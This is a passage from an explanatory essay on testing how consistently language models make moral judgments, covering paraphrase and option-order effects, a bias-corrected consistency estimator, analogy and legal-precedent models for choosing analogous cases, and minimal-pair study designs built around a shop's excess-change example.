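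Rewording a dilemma flipped a model's verdict more often when the model was unsure of the original. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva computed normalized entropy from 14 samples of each of 200 dilemmas and counted flips against a fifteenth, so that the same random draw could not affect both measures. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek (their abstract gives higher figures, 0.37 to 0.71). At an entropy of 0.05, the predicted chance of a flip was still 15% to 25%. A model can therefore give almost the same verdict every time on one wording and a different verdict on another, and more samples of the first wording won't reveal this.

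Newer models look steadier in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), which tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Madur wrote 100 scenarios, including ten pairs that present the same case in two wordings. Each model answered every scenario three times with its reasoning mode off (or, for Gemini, at its minimum) and three times with it on. Every model kept its verdict on 9 or 10 of the 10 pairs in both modes.

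Ten pairs are too few to show much. A model that flips on a quarter of all pairs would still keep at least nine verdicts out of ten about 24% of the time, and all ten about 6% of the time. Madur puts the margin of error at roughly 20 percentage points. Five models did equally well, which is somewhat reassuring, but they all judged the same ten pairs, which may have been easy. He also asked for a yes-or-no judgment, which leaves fewer ways to flip. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 42% of the flips didn't affect whether the narrator was to blame, only whether someone else was too, so they wouldn't have shown up in answers to a yes-or-no question.

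### Reversing the options

An evaluator who always lists "must return it" first can't tell a judgment about the customer from a preference for the first option. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found this problem in an earlier study. That study asked models which people or animals a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". The outcome that spared pets was "Case 1" about three times as often as the outcome that spared humans. A model that tended to pick "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to place more weight on sparing pets.

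Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios with balanced outcomes and gave them to several models in slightly different formats. Mistral-7B-Instruct changed 78% of its answers when the two outcomes swapped places, so it was mostly choosing a label. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B changed 19% of its answers when the outcomes swapped places, 37% when only the labels did, and 20% when "(A)" and "(B)" replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2". Only 12.6% of its answers were the same in all 16 formats.

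Some of this was chance, since the temperature was 0.6. But when double bars merely separated the parts of the prompt, Llama's answers changed only 11% of the time, so chance can hardly explain the larger figures. The models also chose far more accurately when one outcome killed people and the other spared them, so they could follow the instructions. All the models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current systems from their exact rates.

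Reversing the order doesn't remove every bias of this kind. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten more recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, asking both whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it. Suppose a model answers "yes" 40% of the time when asked whether it approves of the customer keeping the change, and "yes" 80% of the time when asked whether it opposes this. It then endorses keeping the money in 40% of its answers to the first question and 20% of its answers to the second. Huang calculates the model's stance as the sum of these two rates minus one, which gives a scale from −1 to 1. Here the stance is −0.4, so the model leans against keeping the money. The difference between the rates, 0.2, measures the model's bias towards answering "yes" regardless of its stance.

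Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91, nearly the maximum, towards the word "no" and towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost none (−0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero). But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B and balanced everything else, Luna had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. An evaluator who had only reversed the yes-or-no question would have thought Luna's answers were unbiased.

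These pulls were strongest where a model was close to undecided, and they disappeared where its view was firm. Reversing the options is therefore a good way to expose a weak anchor. To avoid these pulls, Huang dropped the fixed options. He described the two courses of action, let the model say in its own words what it would do, and had a second model record the decision. The model committed to one course in 97.5% of its replies, and two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored.

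### Changing the task instructions

For the last check, the case and the possible verdicts stay the same while the instructions change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three versions of the task. In the first, the model gives its verdict and then explains it. In the second, the explanation comes first. The third moves the instructions into the *system prompt*, a separate block of standing instructions that precedes the user's message. Across 1,200 texts and four models, verdicts under these structured versions agreed only 67.6% of the time. (The appendix, which breaks the results down by model, has somewhat higher averages of 71% to 78%.)

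On the 100 unedited texts in that sample, moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent of the four models when it was asked the same question again, so passing the first check doesn't guarantee passing the last. The sample exaggerates how often this would happen in ordinary use because it contained equal numbers of each of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable.

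When the models received the story with no instructions, 55% of verdicts changed, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many replies offered sympathy and practical advice instead of a judgment. This is consistent with Huang's success with free text, because his prompts described two courses of action and asked for a decision. An evaluator can let the model answer in its own words, but she still has to ask it for a judgment.

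Using a reasoning mode doesn't replace these checks. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that it raised agreement across all three structured versions by 1.4 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that agreement was 2.7 points higher for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 than for its counterpart V3. In Madur's comparison, switching the mode on changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. It also brought the models somewhat closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed with each other, but that result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests he ran. The amount of reasoning under the providers' "thinking" settings also varied, from an average of 33 tokens (words or fragments of words) per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. Since the mode can change a verdict, the evaluator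 should establish the anchor in the mode she will use for the target.

### Measuring the gap between two wordings

Suppose she asks the model whether the customer must return the change, ten times in each of two wordings, and it answers "yes" nine times with the first and seven times with the second. The gap between the rates is 0.2, and its square is 0.04. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies whether consistency can measure philosophical competence, points out that this squared gap is on average larger than the squared gap between the true rates. Even if the true rates were identical, the two samples would usually differ a little, and squaring makes every difference positive.

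The size of the error is easy to work out. Count each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. Let *p* and *q* be the true rates for the two wordings, *x̄* and *ȳ* the observed rates, and *n* the number of samples for each. An average of *n* independent samples varies around its true value with a variance of Var/*n*, and the variances of two independent averages add up. So the expected value of the naive estimate is

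E[(*x̄* − *ȳ*)²] = (*p* − *q*)² + (Var *X* + Var *Y*)/*n*

The last term is the error, and subtracting it gives an unbiased estimate. The evaluator can estimate the unknown true variances from the samples. For yes-or-no answers, the unbiased sample variance is *x̄*(1 − *x̄*) × *n*/(*n* − 1). For nine "yes" answers out of ten, that is 0.09 × 10/9 = 0.100, and for seven out of ten, it is 0.21 × 10/9 = 0.233. Their sum divided by ten is 0.033, so the corrected estimate is 0.04 − 0.033, or about 0.007. Most of the naive estimate of 0.04 is therefore the amount expected from chance alone. With 90 and 70 "yes" answers out of 100, the naive estimate is still 0.04, but the corrected one is 0.037.

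The corrected estimate can be negative, unlike a squared difference. For example, eight out of ten with both wordings gives −0.036. The evaluator should leave such values as they are, because rounding them up to zero would bring bias back into the average over many pairs. She also shouldn't read 0.007 as proof that these two wordings are equivalent. Ten samples per wording are too few to settle that for one pair, and Oesterheld took 20 to 40.

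A model that says "must return it" about everything would have almost no gap between wordings, so it would score well despite ignoring the case. Oesterheld therefore divides the average corrected gap by the variance of the model's scores across all the questions. The result measures how much the model's answers vary between equivalent wordings relative to how much they vary between different cases.

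A model can also lower its inconsistency score without becoming more consistent, by making its ratings more extreme. Suppose it rates half the cases 0.3 and the other half 0.7, then switches to 0 and 1. The variance across cases rises from 0.04 to 0.25. If the average gap between wordings stays the same, the inconsistency score falls to less than a sixth of what it was.

### When an anchor is firm enough

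A workable rule is to take 20 samples under each of five conditions: the original question, a rewording, the options in reverse order, the opposite question ("may she keep it?" instead of "must she return it?"), and the explanation before the verdict. The model counts as accepting the first judgment if at least 90 of the 100 answers agree with it and every condition has at least 16 out of 20 that do. A model with a true agreement rate of 95% under every condition passes about 98% of the time, and one with a rate of 80% passes less than 1% of the time. The rule is less reliable at catching a model that wavers under only one condition. If the model's agreement rate there is 70%, it still reaches 16 out of 20 about a quarter of the time, so an evaluator who suspects a particular condition should sample it more heavily.

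The thresholds are a matter of convention, but she should set them, like the assumed feature, before she sees any answer about the target. Meeting them doesn't make the judgment correct. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which measures how much typing errors and similar noise change model graders' decisions, calls stability necessary but not sufficient for reliability.

The rule also removes many of the cases on which people most want advice. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54% of the time, while verdicts that blamed the other party flipped 8.9% of the time. Dropping every dilemma with even one flip after a surface edit would have removed 41% of the set. The remaining dilemmas are mostly clear-cut quarrels, on which a model will look more consistent than it is on the rest. If the evaluator filters separately for each model, a model whose verdicts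 flip on every hard case is left with only easy ones and may score better than a model whose verdicts stay the same on some of the hard ones.

She should therefore report how many anchors each model lost, and compare models only on anchors that all of them passed. The discarded cases are still useful if she compares rates instead of verdicts. A model that outputs "must return it" 60% of the time about the change, in every wording, may be treating the question as close or either answer as permissible. If it gives the same answer about the headphones only 10% of the time, it treats the two cases differently, even though it never accepted a judgment about the first.

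## What makes two cases analogous

Once a language model's judgment about the change is firm, the evaluator needs a target case, and resemblance to the anchor case is a poor guide to finding one. Suppose a shop assistant deliberately gives a customer an extra £10 for her birthday. The till, the people and the money are the same as in the anchor case, but the customer may obviously keep the gift. Now suppose a man types the wrong account number and pays his neighbour's water bill instead of his own. This case involves no shop or change, but it is the better target because, as in the anchor case, someone gains from a mistake at another's expense.

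### Shared structure

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave the standard account of this difference in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She separates the attributes of single things, such as being yellow, from relations between things, such as revolving around something. Her main example compares an atom to the solar system. The comparison leaves out the sun's colour and heat but keeps its relation to the planets, which revolve around it as electrons revolve around the nucleus.

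Not every relation carries over, however. The sun is hotter than the planets, but people don't infer that a nucleus is hotter than its electrons. According to Gentner, this is because people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The sun's attraction and greater mass help to explain why the planets revolve around it, but its temperature does not. Once people have matched part of such a system, they infer the rest. In the change case, the assistant's mistake causes the customer's gain, and the gain creates a duty to return it. An evaluator who finds a mistake causing a gain in the headphones case will infer the duty there too.

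Gentner also requires that each thing in one case correspond to only one thing in the other, which makes the headphones case hard to match with the shop assistant's. The shop assistant made the mistake and may also have to pay for it. In the headphones case, a warehouse worker packed the extra pair and the retailer pays. If the evaluator matches the assistant with the worker, both made the mistake, but the worker doesn't bear the loss. If she matches the assistant with the retailer, the mistakes and the losses both correspond, but a person who might lose a day's wages is matched with a company.

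People are reminded of cases mainly by surface details, even though they judge analogies by structure. In a 1993 study, Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus gave people a set of stories and, days later, a second set. Similar characters and objects did most to remind people of the earlier stories, but people rated the soundness of a comparison by the shared plot. An evaluator who writes down the first ten target cases she thinks of will therefore probably list mostly cases that share surface details with the original, such as tills and coins.

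A shared structure still doesn't show that a conclusion about one case holds for the other. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse lays out an analogy between sound and light in two columns, pairing echoes with reflections, loudness with brightness, and pitch with colour. Each row pairs similar properties, and the properties within a column are causally connected. A shared property supports an inference only if it is causally connected to the property being inferred and the two things have no known essential difference. For a moral judgment, the connection has to be one of justification instead of cause. Even if both customers paid by card, for example, that has no bearing on whether they may keep anything.

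Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) turns this into two requirements. The person drawing the analogy must state how the shared features are connected to the conclusion in the original case, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new one. The evaluator therefore has to write something like "the customer must return the money *because* she gained from a mistake", not just "both cases involve a mistake", and then check that the headphones case lacks nothing this reason depends on. If the assistant's lost wages are part of the reason, the analogy fails.

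Both philosophers assume that someone can find out what the conclusion depends on in the original case. A physicist can do this for sound by experiment, but people who agree that the customer must return the change may disagree about why. Courts partly solve this problem by giving reasons for their decisions.

### How a past case binds a later one

Lawyers call the binding part of a decision its *ratio decidendi*, Latin for "the reason for deciding". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example similar to the headphones case. A trustee looks after property for someone else and wrongly gives it to a third person, who accepts it in good faith. The court rules that the recipient must return it because she received trust property, in breach of trust, without paying for it.

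In a later case, the recipient has also used the property as security for a loan. All three parts of the earlier ratio are present, but the court may still let her keep the property by distinguishing the earlier case, on the ground that she relied on the gift to her own disadvantage. The new ruling must keep the three original elements and add to them, and it must still give the original result on the original facts. So the court can't distinguish the earlier case by ruling that recipients who act in good faith may keep trust property, because the first recipient acted in good faith too.

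A ratio can also be hard to state at the right level of generality. In the best-known English-language example, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the bottle of ginger beer was a beverage, but also an article for human use and a thing that could cause injury if made carelessly. Each description extends the decision to a different range of products. The evaluator has the same choice among "excess change", "gain from a mistake" and "gain at another's expense".

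Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, argues that theories on which courts simply apply strict rules ignore the practice of distinguishing, and that theories based on reasons explain it. The most precise of these is John Horty's *reason model*, which draws on work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. Horty sets it beside a weaker alternative, the *result model*. (Both are models of how precedent works, not language models.)

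Both describe a case as a set of *factors*, facts that favour one side or the other. Suppose side P won a past case with the factors {p1, p2; d1}, where those before the semicolon favoured P and the one after it favoured the other side, D. The court gave p1 as its ground.

Under the result model, the ground does not matter. The model requires a decision for P only if the new case is at least as strong for P as the old one, meaning that it has every factor that favoured P in the old case and no factor for D that the old case lacked. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, "from the stronger". The new case {p1; d1} lacks p2, so the court may decide it either way.

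In the reason model, as set out in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026), a decision ranks the court's ground, and any larger reason that includes it, above every reason for the losing side that was present in the case. Later courts must not contradict this ranking. The court in the past case decided for P on ground p1 although d1 was present, so p1 outranks d1. In {p1; d1}, a decision for D would have to rest on d1, and so would rank d1 above p1. This would contradict the earlier ranking, so the court must decide for P.

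If the new case has the factors {p1; d1, d2}, the court can decide either way under both models. The result model doesn't constrain the decision because p2 is missing and d2 is new. Under the reason model, the court can decide for D on the ground of d2, which no earlier decision has ranked against p1, but not on the ground of d1 alone, because an earlier decision ranked p1 above d1.

### The headphones as a new case

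The shop's mistakes fit this scheme easily. Let P stand for "must return it" and D for "may keep it". The factors are:

- p1: the customer gains from a mistake
- p2: a named person bears the loss
- d1: the customer did not cause the mistake
- d2: returning the gain takes effort

| Case | Factors | Result model | Reason model, ground p1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant gives too much change (the anchor) | {p1, p2; d1} | must return | must return |
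| Same, but the customer misled the assistant about which note she paid with | {p1, p2} | must return | must return |
| Self-checkout machine gives too much change, with an attendant beside it | {p1; d1} | open | must return |
| Retailer sends a second pair of headphones, which the customer would have to post back | {p1; d1, d2} | open | open |
| Assistant gives too much change, which the customer notices only at home | {p1, p2; d1, d2} | open | open |

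The headphones case is a poor target even if the evaluator is right that the mistake alone justifies the first verdict. The customer would have to pack and post the second pair, and the change case doesn't show whether that effort outweighs a gain from a mistake. A language model can therefore consistently answer "may keep it" if its reason includes the effort, but if its only reason is that the customer didn't cause the mistake, the answer contradicts the ranking in its first judgment. The evaluator could fix the target by having the retailer send a courier whenever it suits the customer, which removes d2 and leaves the same factors as in the self-checkout machine case.

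The evaluator can use the second row of the table as a test without taking a view about the ground, because she only has to know which side each factor favours. If a language model requires the honest customer to return the change but lets the one who misled the assistant keep it, its verdicts are inconsistent on both models. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) has a similar example about trade secrets. A plaintiff wins one case, and another plaintiff loses a second case that has more factors in the plaintiff's favour and fewer against. A third case then has to go to the plaintiff because of the first decision and to the defendant because of the second.

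A count shows how little the anchor case settles. Four factors make 16 possible cases, which can be judged in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. Only 168 of these satisfy the a fortiori requirement throughout. Of those, 148 require the customer in the anchor case to return the change, and 128 of the 148 let the customer in the headphones case keep the second pair. The other 20 require that customer to return it. The headphones case is the weakest one that contains p1, so requiring a return there forces the same verdict in all eight cases with p1, and there are 20 a fortiori-consistent ways to judge the remaining eight. If the language model also requires the self-checkout customer to return the money, 84 of the 148 ways remain, and 64 of them still let the headphones customer keep the second pair.

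These numbers count patterns but don't measure how likely each one is. They also depend on the assumption that each factor always favours the same side, which holists about reasons reject.

### Whose ground it is

In court, the judge who decides the case gives the ground for the decision. In a test of a language model, the evaluator usually writes the ground herself, as the assumed feature. She can then use the reason model to work out what the language model would be committed to *if* it had decided on that ground. If she hasn't asked the language model for its reason, or doesn't trust its answer, she should use the result model. This assumes the narrowest possible ground, because the result model is the special case of the reason model in which the ground contains every factor favouring the winner (*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers*, 2022).

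Asking a language model for the ground of its judgment helps only if the model doesn't change that ground later. The model might say the change should be returned "because it was a mistake", but the headphones can be kept "because no employee has to pay". This counts as distinguishing in the sense used so far, because it names a difference. But the difference is that the second case lacks a factor present in the first, not that it contains a new one. Mullins discusses a court that does the same thing. An earlier court held that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry his dog, on the ground that the dog was an assistance animal. The dog happened to be on a leash. When a passenger arrives with an unleashed assistance dog, the later court declares that the leash had been part of the ground all along.

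Horty regards enlarging the old ground as a form of overruling, because it removes a ranking, whereas distinguishing a precedent by a new factor adds one to those already in force. Mullins agrees but calls it *constrained* overruling, since the court can't change the earlier outcome or add facts that weren't there. He also proves that if courts may do this without limit, every ground eventually grows to include all the factors on the winning side, and the reason model collapses into the result model. If a language model enlarges its ground whenever someone questions it, its earlier judgments likewise place very little constraint on later ones. An evaluator who hears about the employee's wages should write down the new ground, {p1, p2}, and note that it no longer settles the self-checkout case.

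One could instead treat the missing factor as a new one for the other side, so that "no named person bears the loss" becomes a reason to keep the headphones. Mullins warns that this doesn't always work. In a dispute over trade secrets, bribing one of the plaintiff's employees counts against the defendant, but having bribed nobody doesn't count in his favour. It also matters whether the facts exclude the missing factor or just don't mention it. If the evaluator's description doesn't say who pays for the headphones, one language model may assume that the company does and another that the packer does, so they would be judging different cases. The evaluator should therefore specify who pays.

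Yes-or-no factors don't record degree. Returning the headphones might take a two-minute walk or a two-hour drive, and a verdict about one hardly settles the other. When Horty extended the reason model to features that come in degrees, it became equivalent to the result model again. His *Modifying the reason model* revises it to keep the two distinct. A factor can also support another factor, which in turn supports an outcome. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty let earlier decisions constrain these intermediate steps as well as the final outcome. For example, "the shop docks the assistant's pay" and "the stallholder owns the stock" could both support the intermediate factor "a named person bears the loss". An evaluator can then check whether the language model identifies that factor in both cases before asking for a verdict.

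### Where the shared feature comes from

This theory does not specify which facts are factors. The evaluator can take them from a moral or legal theory, what people find relevant, past decisions, or the language model.

An evaluator can use a moral theory to decide in advance which feature makes two cases analogous and which differences to ignore, but theories disagree about this. Suppose a retailer mistakenly sends a customer a second pair of headphones, and returning them takes some effort. Someone who judges acts by their outcomes will weigh that effort against the retailer's loss. Someone who thinks the second pair still belongs to the retailer will think the effort affects only who should pay the postage. An evaluator who chooses either theory assumes that the language model should follow it, and a mismatch may show only that the model doesn't follow that theory.

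She could avoid choosing a theory by asking people whether the effort makes a difference. This assumes that their reactions reflect what is relevant, but the order of the questions can affect those reactions. It also makes public opinion the standard again, though only for whether a difference matters, not for the verdict.

Past decisions, at least in law, come with reasons, and many courts have tested them against new facts. An evaluator who relies on these decisions must assume that they are largely consistent and deserve to be followed. Courts often have to follow a precedent even if they think it was wrong, but a language model has no such duty to follow its own earlier answer.

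Past cases also don't settle which feature matters. The change case alone fits both a rule about mistakes and a rule about who bears the loss. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that training data does for a language model what precedent does for a judge. The model and the judge both extract patterns from earlier cases and extend them to a new one, and both can find that several rules fit the earlier cases equally well. Judges then choose among the rules by appealing to considerations such as justice or policy, and companies try to give their language models principles for the same purpose.

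Comparing a language model to a judge helps explain how past cases are extended to new ones, but it makes training data sound more orderly than it is. A judge can look up which court decided a case, on what ground, and whether another court has overruled it. Training data mixes court judgments with forum arguments and novels, without ranking them by authority. If a language model generalizes from the wrong feature of a case, there may be no written opinion where a reader could find the mistake.

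The remaining source is the language model itself. The evaluator asks it which features of the change case matter and builds the target from its answer. A mismatch is then harder to explain away, because the model supplied the feature. This method assumes that the model can recognise relevant features. It also assumes that the verdict depends on the proposed feature, which requires a separate test.

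### Whether language models can find the relevant features

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested this second assumption in *Discerning What Matters*. They gave six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, twelve moral dilemmas from published collections. For each dilemma, the models had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without an answer key.

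Four of the six language models did significantly better than the public at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 586 new assessors and twelve unpublished scenarios, which they describe as burying the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time, three models did significantly worse than the public and none did better.

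The study reports each difference as a log-odds coefficient *β*, where 0 means no difference from the public. The percentages below are the chance that assessors prefer the language model's answer to the public's, calculated as 1/(1 + e^−*β*).

| Language model | Published dilemmas | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
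| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The "striking reversal" that Kilov and colleagues report is a set of moderate shifts in preference, and only Claude's and DeepSeek's preferences actually reversed. The cause is also uncertain. Kilov and colleagues say they used three strategies to write the new scenarios but list only two: removing morally loaded language and testing whether the language models ask for clarification. Adding irrelevant details isn't on the list. Removing the loaded words may have affected the models' answers more than adding the details did. The published dilemmas may also have been in the models' training data.

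The human baseline was stronger than the label "the public" suggests, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each dilemma but took each language model's first answer. A new group of people wrote the answers to the new scenarios, which could explain some of the shift. GPT-4o rewrote those scenarios, so it may have found them easier than its competitors did. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five questions. They may be no better at judging what is relevant, or lay assessors may not reward that skill.

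All six language models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the design flaw that the study identifies is still important for evaluators. A two-sentence story about excess change consists almost entirely of relevant facts, so the evaluator has done most of the selecting for a language model that picks out the right feature.

Recognising a relevant difference is a related skill, and Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have judged differences relevant too readily. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models attack and repair definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a game is an activity done for fun". One copy of a model proposes a counterexample, a case that the definition gets wrong, then another copy revises the definition, and the process repeats. In one successful counterexample, a stressed professional poker player takes no pleasure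 in playing, yet poker is still a game.

Five people trained in philosophy or linguistics, including the two researchers, judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Opus's verdict differed from a person's in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted. For instance, Opus accepted children's make-believe as a game without fixed rules, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five people said it was not a game.

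The human verdicts can't be treated as correct answers, because people agreed only weakly with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people scored between 0.10 and 0.38, while Opus and the human majority scored 0.42. Opus therefore ranked the counterexamples much as people did but set a lower bar for accepting them. Polling people about relevance is also of limited use to an evaluator, since even trained judges often disagree about whether a single case refutes a definition.

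Repairing the definitions brought little improvement. In chains that mixed language models from three companies, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped rising after the second round. Drucker and Mahowald found that the longer definitions increasingly resembled lists of special cases. An evaluator could end up with a similar list if she adds an exception to her assumed feature whenever an answer doesn't fit it. She could then account for every case so far, but the list wouldn't help her predict the next one.

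Distinguishing two cases resembles giving a counterexample, because both involve claiming that a feature is present but the expected verdict doesn't follow. If language models accept weak counterexamples to definitions, they may also accept weak distinctions between moral cases, though the study didn't test that. An evaluator can check by offering some clearly irrelevant distinctions. If a language model agrees that the customer may keep the second pair because the headphones are white, its agreement that the effort of posting them matters is very weak evidence that the effort does matter.

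## Measuring which features change a model's judgment

A language model can agree that a difference between two cases matters and still give verdicts that don't depend on it. An evaluator can test this by altering only that feature and asking again. She can't use the cases about the change and the headphones as they stand, because they differ in who bears the loss, whether the customer gained money or goods, and how much trouble it would be to put things right.

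### Building a family of cases

A researcher can begin with a story in which a mistake at the till leaves a customer with something extra, and the customer notices at the door. The extra is either £20 in change or a second pair of headphones worth £20. The loss falls either on the shop assistant, out of her wages, or on the company that owns the shop. Together, these options give four cases. Any two that differ in only one feature are a *minimal pair*, and all four form a *crossed design* because each version of one feature appears with each version of the other.

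*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) uses ready-made families of this kind from ETHICS, an older collection of moral test cases. In one family, the cases differ only in the words after "because". The narrator claims to be justified in expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their anniversary, because it is the narrator's birthday, because his brother has died, or because the narrator cheated on him. ETHICS labels the first two claims reasonable and the other two unreasonable.

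To swap the people in a case, it helps to write the case before deciding who they are. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflicts in which the narrator has plainly behaved badly. Language models wrote the conflicts with placeholders for the wrongdoer and the victim, and the researchers added the genders afterwards. In one conflict, the narrator keeps bees with a partner, spends the money they had set aside for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and asks whether this was reasonable. The two versions open with "I am a man" and "I am a woman".

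An evaluator can also add details that should not affect the model's judgment. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put unrelated anecdotes before moral cases. Some were pleasant, such as a description of a picnic, and others were unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell. They removed any anecdote that taught a moral lesson or could excuse bad behaviour, as a death in the family might, and often put the word "Later" between the anecdote and the case. Because any anecdote makes the prompt longer, they also included neutral ones, such as one about getting ready for work. Comparing the effects of unpleasant and neutral anecdotes gives better evidence about unpleasantness than comparing an unpleasant anecdote with none.

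### Checking what else changed

Si and colleagues had a different language model from the one that wrote each conflict check it for hidden hints of gender, realism, and whether the behaviour was as serious as intended. Experts then removed the conflicts that still seemed unnatural or contained revealing hints. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used GPT-4o to add context to existing dilemmas and reviewed the results by hand. They had to reword some of the original dilemmas first, so they also compared numerical summaries of the texts' meaning. The reworded dilemmas had an average similarity of 0.90 to their originals, compared with 0.27 for randomly matched ones. This kind of comparison will detect a change of subject, but it would probably miss a change from "the assistant pays" to "the company pays", which could reverse the verdict.

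Reading the cases closely reveals more unintended changes. In one of Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One variant replaces "a group of hostages" with "your family" and changes almost nothing else. Another is supposed to make the consequences explicit without altering them, but it adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang, and the original doesn't mention further crimes. If a model becomes more likely to approve of killing the leader, it may be responding to this extra benefit rather than to the emphasis on saving the hostages. The variants that stress consequences or emotion are also 10 to 12 words longer on average than the originals, and the study has no variants with neutral additions to compare them with.

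In GAMA-Bench's conflicts within couples, either a man wrongs his girlfriend or a woman wrongs her boyfriend, so the victim's gender changes along with the wrongdoer's. If a model judges the man more harshly, the cause may be his gender or his victim's. Adding same-sex couples would cover all four gender combinations and separate the two effects. The conflicts set in public places avoid this problem because only the narrator's gender changes.

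The shop cases have a similar flaw. An assistant who has to make up a loss from her wages is a person, but readers will also assume that she is not well paid. If the verdict changes when the company pays instead, the model may be responding to hardship rather than to whether a person bears the loss. A version in which the loss falls on the prosperous owner of a small shop would help separate the two. The evaluator can also ask the model factual questions about each case, such as who made the mistake and what the extra item is worth. If those answers change between versions when they shouldn't, the evaluator has changed more than she meant to.

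### Average effects and flip rates

Suppose she has asked about all four cases many times. The figures in this table are invented.

| Share of "must return it" answers | Cash | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant bears the loss | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| The company bears the loss | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The *average effect* of a feature is the difference it makes to the rate of a given verdict, averaged over all the pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. With *k* such pairs, and with *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ for the rates with and without the feature in pair *i*, it is

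average effect = (1/*k*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)

This model's verdict depends mainly on who bears the loss. Having the assistant bear it instead of the company raises the rate by 0.55 for cash and 0.56 for goods, an average of 0.555. Changing the loss from goods to cash raises the rate by 0.03 when the assistant bears it and 0.04 when the company does, an average of 0.035.

The two cases she started with are in opposite corners of the table, at 0.95 and 0.36. The gap of 0.59 is the sum of the two average effects. From that pair alone, she could have attributed the whole gap to either feature.

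With 100 samples per case, each average effect in this table has a standard error of about 0.04, so an effect of 0.035 could easily be chance. She would need about 480 samples per case for an effect of that size to be twice its standard error. Even then, she would have measured the effect in only one story about one shop. She would need many families of cases to say anything about cash in general.

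A feature's flip rate doesn't always track its average effect. If she takes the majority answer as the model's verdict, changing who bears the loss flips both pairs and changing the form of the gain flips neither. But a feature that moves every case from 0.60 to 0.90 has a large effect and flips none of them, while one that moves a case from 0.52 to 0.48 flips it with an effect of only 0.04. If a feature moves half the cases from 0.20 to 0.80 and the other half from 0.80 to 0.20, it flips all of them with an average effect of zero.

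If she takes only one sample per case, chance produces flips as well. For a pair with rates *p* and *q*, the probability that two single answers differ is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = noise floor + (*p* − *q*)²

where the noise floor is the average for the two cases of how often each disagrees with itself. For cash against goods, the expected flip rate is 29.7%, which would be alarming if the noise floor were not 29.6%. For the assistant against the company, it is 60.4%. What remains after subtracting the noise floor is the squared gap between the rates. Squaring keeps movements in opposite directions from cancelling out, but it also hides which way the verdict moved, so she needs the average effect as well.

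### When features interact

Now suppose the rates had been these, which are also invented.

| Share of "must return it" answers | Cash | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant bears the loss | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The company bears the loss | 0.90 | 0.30 |

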